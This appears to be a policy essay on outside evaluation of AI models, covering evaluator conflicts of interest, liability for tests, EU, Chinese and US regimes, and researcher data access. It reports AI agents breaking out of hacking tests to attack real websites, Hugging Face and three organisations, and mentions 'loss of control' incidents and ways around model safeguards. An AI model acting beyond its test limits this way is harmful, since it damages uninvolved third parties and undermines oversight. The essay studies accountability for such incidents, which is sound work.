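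Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. Apollo Research generally charges clients the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the result and excludes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and a workspace.

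An evaluator that refuses payment avoids one conflict of interest, but it still needs the company to give it access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details. A harsh report on the pilot could make those negotiations harder. This isn't evidence that Transluce will soften its criticism, but it would face pressure to do so even if it had paid for its own computers.

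Goodfire poses a different problem because its work resembles a supplier's. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The Forum's conditions would rule out evaluators that do other significant commercial business with the developer.

Pressure on a developer's employees can also weaken an evaluation. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had violated its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could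 lose some of their best sources, whatever the reason for the firings.

METR's public disagreement with Anthropic shows that evaluators sometimes criticise a company that gives them access. But it is hard to know how common this is, since outsiders can't see the criticisms that evaluators decide not to make.

### Evidence from factory inspections in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on this question comes from pollution control, where researchers can measure how often auditors are wrong. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories had to undergo pollution audits, and under the existing system each chose and paid its own auditor.

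The researchers randomly moved 233 of the factories to a system that assigned auditors at random and paid each one a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Their more honest audits also led factories to reduce their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

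This is good evidence that auditors respond to who hires, pays and checks them. It is weaker evidence for any single reform, because the factories received all the reforms together. The repeat measurements alone might account for much of the effect, and they are far easier to arrange for a chimney than for an AI model. An engineer can take a second reading and compare two numbers, but researchers have no agreed unit for a model's tendency to deceive, and a second team would need the same access as the first. NPR reports that evaluators struggle to show that their results are meaningful outside the settings they tested.

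### Secrets that leave with the evaluator

A diligent evaluator creates the opposite problem, since it may learn things that a competitor would pay for. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's researchers have seen the redacted information, and METR is also preparing to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. One small nonprofit would then know confidential details about two competing companies. There is no sign that METR has passed anything on.

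Contracts offer some protection. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 forbid evaluators from using confidential information for anything but their work. One releases the evaluator from most obligations after two years, but trade secrets stay protected while they remain secret. Apollo Research also tries to share sensitive information with as few of its people as practical.

These rules work better for documents than for know-how. Suppose an evaluator watches one company spend six months on a training method and then abandon it. A year later she assesses a rival that has just started using the same method, and she asks why the company expects it to work. She has copied no files and may not have meant to reveal anything, but the rival's engineers could learn a lot from her question.

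The risk grows when evaluators change jobs. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim compares the movement of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry. Hashim notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a US professor in economics, philosophy or political science. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the company. If she joins a competitor instead, she takes her knowledge of the first company with her.

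### What the remedies cost

Some ways of making an evaluator less dependent on a developer make leaks more likely, and some ways of preventing leaks make it more dependent. An evaluator with five clients can survive losing one, but it holds the secrets of five competitors. If it worked for only one developer, it would have no other client to leak to, but it might have to close if that developer left.

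*Pooled funding* would weaken a developer's control over an evaluator's income without letting more people see the developer's secrets. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. Someone independent would have to run the fund, because a committee of developers could still prefer lenient evaluators. Unless developers also had a duty to admit the evaluators that the fund supports, a company could refuse access to the ones it disliked.

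*Random assignment* is harder to copy from Gujarat because AI evaluators are few and specialised. A simple draw could send experts on biological weapons to examine whether a training run encourages deception. An independent body could instead draw from a separate list of qualified evaluators for each kind of assessment. But if a list had only two or three names, each evaluator on it would soon have worked inside most of the large developers.

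Accreditation could exclude evaluators with poor skills or close business ties to developers, but it risks producing box-ticking. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan takes nearly the opposite view, that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Both could be right, depending on whether the law requires evaluators to fill in a form or gives them the power to follow up on what they find.

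*Cooling-off periods* delay a move from evaluator to developer, or between developers. OpenAI's protocol for its pilots covers them, along with the disclosure of conflicts of interest. A year's wait would make much technical knowledge less valuable, since AI methods change quickly. But a young researcher might not become an evaluator if it meant waiting a year before taking one of the best-paid jobs in the field. The evaluator's employer could pay people during the wait, but this would make every assessment more expensive.

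*Limits on serving competitors* would do less damage if they applied to people rather than organisations. METR, for example, could work for both Anthropic and OpenAI but bar researchers who saw one company's training methods from working with the other for a fixed time. A small nonprofit may not have enough specialists for two separate teams, so the limit should cover only those who saw the most sensitive material.

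*Publication without the developer's veto* is the most contentious remedy. The Forum's letter would give evaluators full editorial control and allow only time-limited redactions, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Developers could still use these redactions to hide a lot, since almost any detail of a training run is arguably intellectual property. But abolishing redactions would revive McCandlish's worry that publication could hand competitors a roadmap.

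A second evaluator could resolve part of this dispute by reading the unredacted report under the same confidentiality rules and stating publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. This would be the closest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, though a few more people would know the secrets. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Someone besides OpenAI's managers will therefore have a full account, but the committee still belongs to the organisation under assessment. Confidential computing may eventually reduce how much evaluators need to see.

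Pooled funding and a confidential second reader look like the best combination to try first. They address both money and redaction, and expose secrets to far fewer people than regular rotation among developers would.

### Rules in California and Washington

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked experts to recommend whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to embed evaluators, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Their report was due in November 2026, but it is unclear whether they met the deadline.

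The federal approach is voluntary. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord and pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". They also pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. CNBC reported in October that the push for outside evaluators had not settled how they would be funded, how much access they would get, or who they would report to.

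A loose commitment can make a stricter one easier to forget. OpenAI said its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stricter pledge of employee-like access.

Congress could make testing compulsory by passing the Frontier Act. The California Republican Jay Obernolte supports the bill, and the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on it in September. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. O'Shaughnessy expects an international system to be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one.

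### Who answers for a test that harms outsiders?

Tests can harm people who have no connection to the developer or the evaluator. Jefferson Public Radio reports that AI agents attacked business and government websites in 2026 during tests of their hacking skills. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

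Several parties may share responsibility for such an accident. The developer built the model and may have supplied the computers, a contractor may have designed the test, and a government institute may have asked for it. Each could blame the others, and the victim would have no way to tell who was right. California has started by suing the developer, OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

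If a test on the developer's systems causes a breach, it makes sense for the developer to be the first to compensate the victim. The developer usually knows the most about what the model can do, and it can afford to pay. It could then recover the money from a contractor whose mistake caused the breach. If a contractor or institute runs the model on its own systems, it should bear the primary responsibility instead, unless the developer concealed a known danger. In both cases, the parties should agree before the test who must keep the model isolated from the outside world and who can stop the test.

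This could be hard on small evaluators, since one serious breach might bankrupt a nonprofit. A pooled fund could pay for their insurance. The Forum's letter also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. That protection should cover evaluators who publish unflattering findings, but not those who damage a third party's computers.

After an accident, someone also has to establish what happened. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.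 When an accident harms outsiders, the developer shouldn't decide how long the investigators can stay, and the investigators shouldn't include anyone who helped run the test.

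## What changes when the government does the testing?

METR and Apollo Research work inside AI companies by invitation. They negotiate what they may see, and the company can release its model regardless of what they find. A state has powers that no private evaluator has. It can make it illegal to refuse access. It can test with classified knowledge, such as what its intelligence services have learned about a terrorist group's failed attempts to make a nerve agent. And it can penalise a company with a fine, a ban or a cancelled contract.

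A government body may have only some of these powers. The UK AI Security Institute has access to state secrets but tests models by agreement, so it could not hold back GPT-5.5 after finding a way around the model's safeguards. The European Commission can demand access and impose fines, but it has no intelligence service of its own.

### The EU's powers, from request to fine

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of the most advanced ones must address risks of large-scale harm, including nuclear and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

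The process normally starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

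The Office can run its own evaluation of the model if the answers are inadequate, or to investigate a large-scale risk, for example after an alert from the Commission's panel of scientific experts. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and to request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. According to the law firm CMS, the draft of the detailed rules also mentioned model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model.

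The Commission can then require a *corrective measure*, telling a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recall on 11 September 2026 when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. A developer can switch off a model for European customers if it runs only on the developer's servers, but a recall may achieve very little if people have already downloaded the weights.

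The last step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request, refusing access for an evaluation or disobeying a corrective measure, so the earlier steps are compulsory. The procedural rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and consider a written reply before imposing a fine.

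### Who keeps the Commission's secrets?

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps apply the law, to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their task, must protect it against cyberattack, and must delete it once they no longer need it for that task. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that the procedural rules, in force since 10 August 2026, also protect confidential information when a provider asks to see the Commission's file.

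The Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately. Officials also decide for themselves when they have finished with a file, and outsiders can't easily check this.

Commercial favouritism may be a bigger worry in Brussels than surveillance. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who speaks for the Act's enforcement, also oversees "tech sovereignty", the effort to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. An official with both jobs has a reason to be stricter with an American developer than with a French one. There is no sign that this has happened, but Help Net Security expects the new powers to add to existing tension with US companies.

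### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or the 29th according to Mondaq. One set asked about security, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor models already on the market. Mondaq says the other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that a request doesn't establish a violation.

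The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the Hugging Face attack and the three breaches during Anthropic's evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says the Office had first found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient. A private evaluator that reached the same conclusion could only have complained publicly.

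Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, perhaps partly because the agents caused the damage during tests, not while serving customers in Europe. If it doesn't apply, the EU's powers are weakest before a model's release, when Apollo Research thinks oversight matters most.

The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, it will depend heavily on what companies tell it and on the experts it can appoint.

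### China's combined test of safety and speech

China's government checks chatbots before their public release, and its test covers political content as well as safety. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't need this assessment, even if the model is dangerous.

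*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003, 2024), issued by a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, lets a company test its own service or hire an outside agency. It lists 31 risks in five categories and requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, but the figures here are from the 2024 document.

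| Category | Risks | Minimum questions | Safety or speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 | Mostly speech (subversion, harm to the national image), with some safety (terrorism, violence) |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Both |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work | 5 | 100 | Neither, mainly commercial law |
| Violations of personal rights, including health and privacy | 7 | 140 | Mostly safety |
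| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses, such as medicine | 2 | 40 | Safety |

The minimums come from a rule requiring at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two categories and at least 20 for each of the others. They total 1,130, so the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

The assessor samples at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers, counted across all categories together, must be acceptable. If the sample contained 20 questions about medical accuracy and similar matters, a chatbot could get every one of them wrong and still pass.

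Two separate banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The first contains questions the chatbot should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two categories. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 from this bank.

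The second bank is useful for safety because it stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. It also prevents the chatbot from avoiding politics. A model would fail if it declined to discuss China's system of government or answered in a way the assessor considers subversive.

This makes the two purposes very hard to separate. A company's score rises by the same amount whether its model refuses to write terrorist propaganda or refuses to argue against one-party rule. Its engineers would probably use the same filters for both, and the regulator can truthfully describe the whole process as a security assessment.

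The 2024 document tells providers to watch for dangers involving biological and chemical weapons, and for models that deceive people or copy themselves, but none of these has its own entry among the 31 risks. A foreign government could test for excessive refusals, as China does, without copying its list of risks.

### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means giving truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

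Agencies mostly assess compliance by reading what the vendor provides. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told them to request at least four things: the rules for acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and tests, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask about the model's hidden instructions, its content filters and the vendor's own bias tests. One such test uses pairs of prompts, such as requests to defend a Republican tax plan and a Democratic one, to check whether the model's answers are equally careful.

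Vought's memo sets no pass mark and doesn't require agencies to run their own tests. It advises them to avoid demanding secrets such as model weights. If an agency finds a violation and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can end the contract. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It expires after two years unless the government extends it. The Department of Energy has passed the rules on to its contracting officers in *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026).

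The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) defends the order as protection against answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A government has good reason to care about this, because an official who uses a chatbot to summarise evidence needs to know that nobody has slanted the summary. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found the memo much less political than the order, and closer to the usual treatment of high-risk contracts.

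Hickok (2026) argues in Lawfare that the memo is too weak, because vendors evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny. Officials could also use the memo too aggressively. Suppose a model gives the main arguments for and against affirmative action. One agency could consider this neutral, while another could object that it treats an ideological dogma as respectable. Neither agency has a threshold to apply, so the vendor may find it easiest to guess what the current administration wants and train the model to match. Everyone else who uses the model would then get those answers too.

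The order is still far narrower than China's rules. If a model fails the test, the government cannot buy it, but the developer can keep selling it to the public. Being free to sell to the public gives less protection to a company that depends on federal contracts.

### When the customer can also punish

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) shows how far a government customer's power can extend beyond its own purchases. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in detail.

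One of the department's agencies had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

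On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label for companies whose products could expose the government to sabotage or spying. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

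Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a hearing. She found that the official justification amounted to a four-page memorandum, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

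On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would restrict Claude in ways that interfered with military work. It accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

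The Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but it doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the company asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided two days later, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree to a rehearing.

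The department has a serious argument for choosing another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that a company supplying critical military technology creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. A commander can't plan an operation around software that may refuse to help. Judge Lin said the department was free to switch suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. But the argument doesn't explain why contractors should have to drop Claude in work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's original directive demanded.

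Nobody outside the government could easily have checked how the department used Claude. The restrictions on its use existed only in the contract. The military version recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see them or block a request. If officials had used the model to profile Americans in bulk, only the department would have had a record of it. A government that controls both the tool and its logs can be as hard to oversee as any AI company.

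### Public accountability against political pressure

Government testing still has advantages. A state tester doesn't need the developer's fees, and its staff can get security clearances. The government is also more accountable than a small nonprofit. The Anthropic lawsuits forced it to produce its internal memorandum and emails, so a judge could compare the official reasons with what officials had said at the time. If a private evaluator quietly dropped a finding to please a client, there would probably be no such record.

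A government tester doesn't depend on a developer's sales, but it can still be biased. A government that buys AI wants the model to do what its departments need, and a tester who reports to the same leaders could feel pressure to treat a refusal to help with surveillance as a defect. CAISI, the US testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, not the Defense Department. This gives it some protection from defence officials, but not from a president, who can give orders to every agency.

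The case for government testing is strongest for dangers such as nerve agents, which worry governments of any party, and weakest for questions about ideology or the government's own use of AI.

### What separates one regime from another

| Regime | Published criteria | Chance to respond | Judicial review | Tester separate from enforcer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legal duties and a voluntary code, but no single pass mark | Written reply before a fine | EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine | No, though the Commission can appoint outside experts |
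| China's pre-release test | Risks, question numbers and pass marks | No appeal procedure in the 2024 document | Weak, since the ruling party leads the courts | Partly: company or agency tests, regulator decides |
| US "woke AI" order | Two principles, no pass mark | Vendor can correct the problem | Courts can hear contract disputes | Partly: vendor tests, agency judges and can end the contract |
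| US supply chain designation | Broad legal definitions | Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, with conflicting results so far | No, the Defense Secretary decides and enforces |

Published criteria help a company predict the result, but they can still be political. China's are the most precise of the four and also the most political. Precision can make government control easier, because a company knows exactly how many refusals its model needs to pass. Publishing the criteria is more valuable where citizens can use them to object to what is being tested.

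A *chance to respond* matters most before the penalty takes effect. In April 2026, the Washington court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A smaller company facing heavy losses might have given in within a week. The EU's procedure is better in this respect, although in an emergency the Commission can shorten the usual hearing on a corrective measure.

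Judicial review is the clearest difference between the EU and US regimes and China's. The California ruling shows that it can expose a punishment whose stated reasons don't hold up. This can happen only if the government doesn't control the court and a company is willing to sue a powerful customer. Even then, review is slow, and judges tend to defer to governments on national security.

Separating the tester from the enforcer would do most to prevent a government from adjusting a test result to suit a decision already made. The tester could record its method before seeing the model and send its findings to the developer and the enforcer at the same time. The enforcer could still ignore the findings, but it could not rewrite them without the developer noticing. None of the four regimes fully does this. In the EU, the simplest change would be to let the appointed experts publish a summary of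 their conclusions before the Commission decides on a penalty. In the US, CAISI would need a legal mandate that protects its staff from dismissal over a result. Moving it to a different department would not be enough, because the same president would still be in charge.

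## How much should researchers, journalists and civil society be able to check?

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, so researchers, journalists and campaign groups don't need the developer's invitation or a legal power. They can usually publish without asking permission, and they can study subjects officials might prefer to avoid, such as how a chatbot describes the government. But they normally have only black-box access, which the company can end by closing their accounts.

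### What a chat window can reveal

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a large outside test of chatbots. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers on qualities such as accuracy, sourcing and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing flaws in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

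The broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers, so they stand to gain if the chatbots do badly. This matters less than it would in a confidential assessment, because anyone who doubts their findings can ask the same chatbots similar questions.

Querying can also reveal unequal treatment. A tester could ask a chatbot about a rejected benefit claim 1,000 times, changing only the claimant's name, and compare the advice.

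Outside testing can't measure how often real users get bad answers, because the testers choose the questions. The 45% figure covers only answers to the broadcasters' questions, and only the companies have the logs that could show what happens in ordinary use. Outsiders also can't tell from the answers whether a company already knew about a problem, and they learn nothing about models that only the company's staff can use.

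### Bans, legal threats and costs

Developers' terms of service often forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which many safety tests try to do. A researcher who asks for a phishing email in fifty different ways looks much like a fraudster. The company may close her account, and she may worry that it will sue her.

Social media researchers have faced such pressure for years. A team at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the adverts they saw. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the team stop, and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. It cited its privacy obligations under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

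Cost can also keep outsiders away. The social network X steered researchers it had rejected towards paid access, according to Marsh and Seiling's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026). The level of access it offered approved researchers cost everyone else at least $5,000 a month.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. A *legal safe harbour* would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, if the researcher follows established practice for disclosing security flaws. A *technical safe harbour* would protect the same research from account closures. Its most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Otherwise, a company could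 withdraw protection from researchers whose findings embarrassed it.

Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told a workshop in October 2024 that legal protections for software security testing need to cover other AI risks explicitly, such as discrimination and harmful outputs (summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Under existing law, someone who tests whether passwords can be stolen could have better protection than someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people with Muslim names.

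A researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that his process was essentially to write a paper and put it online. A flaw in one developer's model can affect every company that has built a product on it, so telling only the developer may leave many users exposed.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented *coordinated flaw disclosure*, which adapts the system that software engineers use for security holes. Developers would publish fuller descriptions of their models, and software would help verify reported flaws. An adjudication process would handle disputes, and the scheme would expand to cover new uses of AI as they became common. Adjudication is especially useful for AI because people often disagree about whether a system's behaviour is a flaw, whereas a security failure such as a stolen password is clear. A company could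 defend a slanted answer, for example, as a reasonable summary.

Developers have adopted parts of these ideas. Since 2024, Anthropic has paid invited testers to find general ways around its safeguards, through a programme run by the company HackerOne. The programme helps people who work on problems the developer has chosen, but not a journalist who wants to investigate something else. The AI Evaluator Forum was still asking for protection from retaliatory lawsuits in 2026, which suggests that the companies' promises remain too weak for many evaluators.

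### The EU's right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the data that online platforms hold. This right applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern *systemic risks*, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or mental health.

Article 40 of the Act lets researchers ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and how many likes they received. Researchers don't have to belong to an institution or live in the EU. But X accepted only 4.7% of such requests in May 2024, and told the European Commission that three part-time employees assessed them. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers.

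Researchers can also go to court. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to public data before Hungary's elections, as Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) describe in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. In July, the Commission accepted X's promise to state in its terms that eligible researchers may *scrape* (automatically collect) public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, welcomes this but warns that X may have made the promise only to avoid daily penalties. The new terms resemble a legal safe harbour, though X agreed to them only after a fine.

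Non-public data, such as which posts a user saw or how a platform's experiments turned out, is available only to *vetted researchers*. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by Ireland's media regulator, lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
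- request only what they need, for only as long as they need it
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
- publish their results free of charge.

The regulator in the country where a platform has its EU base decides on researchers' requests for the platform's data. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered when it published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, but it gives only an initial opinion. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) say a decision should normally take no more than 80 working days. Once a request is approved, the platform can ask for changes to it. Commercial secrecy isn't an automatic reason to refuse access, though it may justify tighter security.

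Anyone who requests personal data must comply with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. If the research is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, they must assess that risk first. The regulator can require them to work in a *secure processing environment*, where they analyse the data without receiving a copy. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* notes that the regulator can end their access if they stop meeting the conditions.

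### The first applications

Two computer scientists and a legal scholar applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. They wanted to study whether hidden influencer marketing and political live streams had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected their request in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that they couldn't prove they were researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority.

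Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, nobody had yet obtained data. Regulators had still approved no applications in September, according to conference notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

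One account conflicts with this. Twelve days before those notes, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. But AlgorithmWatch's announcement, from the week the rules took effect, describes only a request for access.

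Approval won't guarantee reliable data, because the platforms supply it themselves. In November, a Commission official said researchers would need to compare the data with other sources, such as advertising registers and court documents, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

### Does this right cover chatbots?

The data access rules in the EU's Digital Services Act will cover at least part of ChatGPT. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties start in January 2027. Researchers could then ask, for example, how ChatGPT chooses which news sites to cite.

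The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It is unclear how far the new duties extend to conversations that don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

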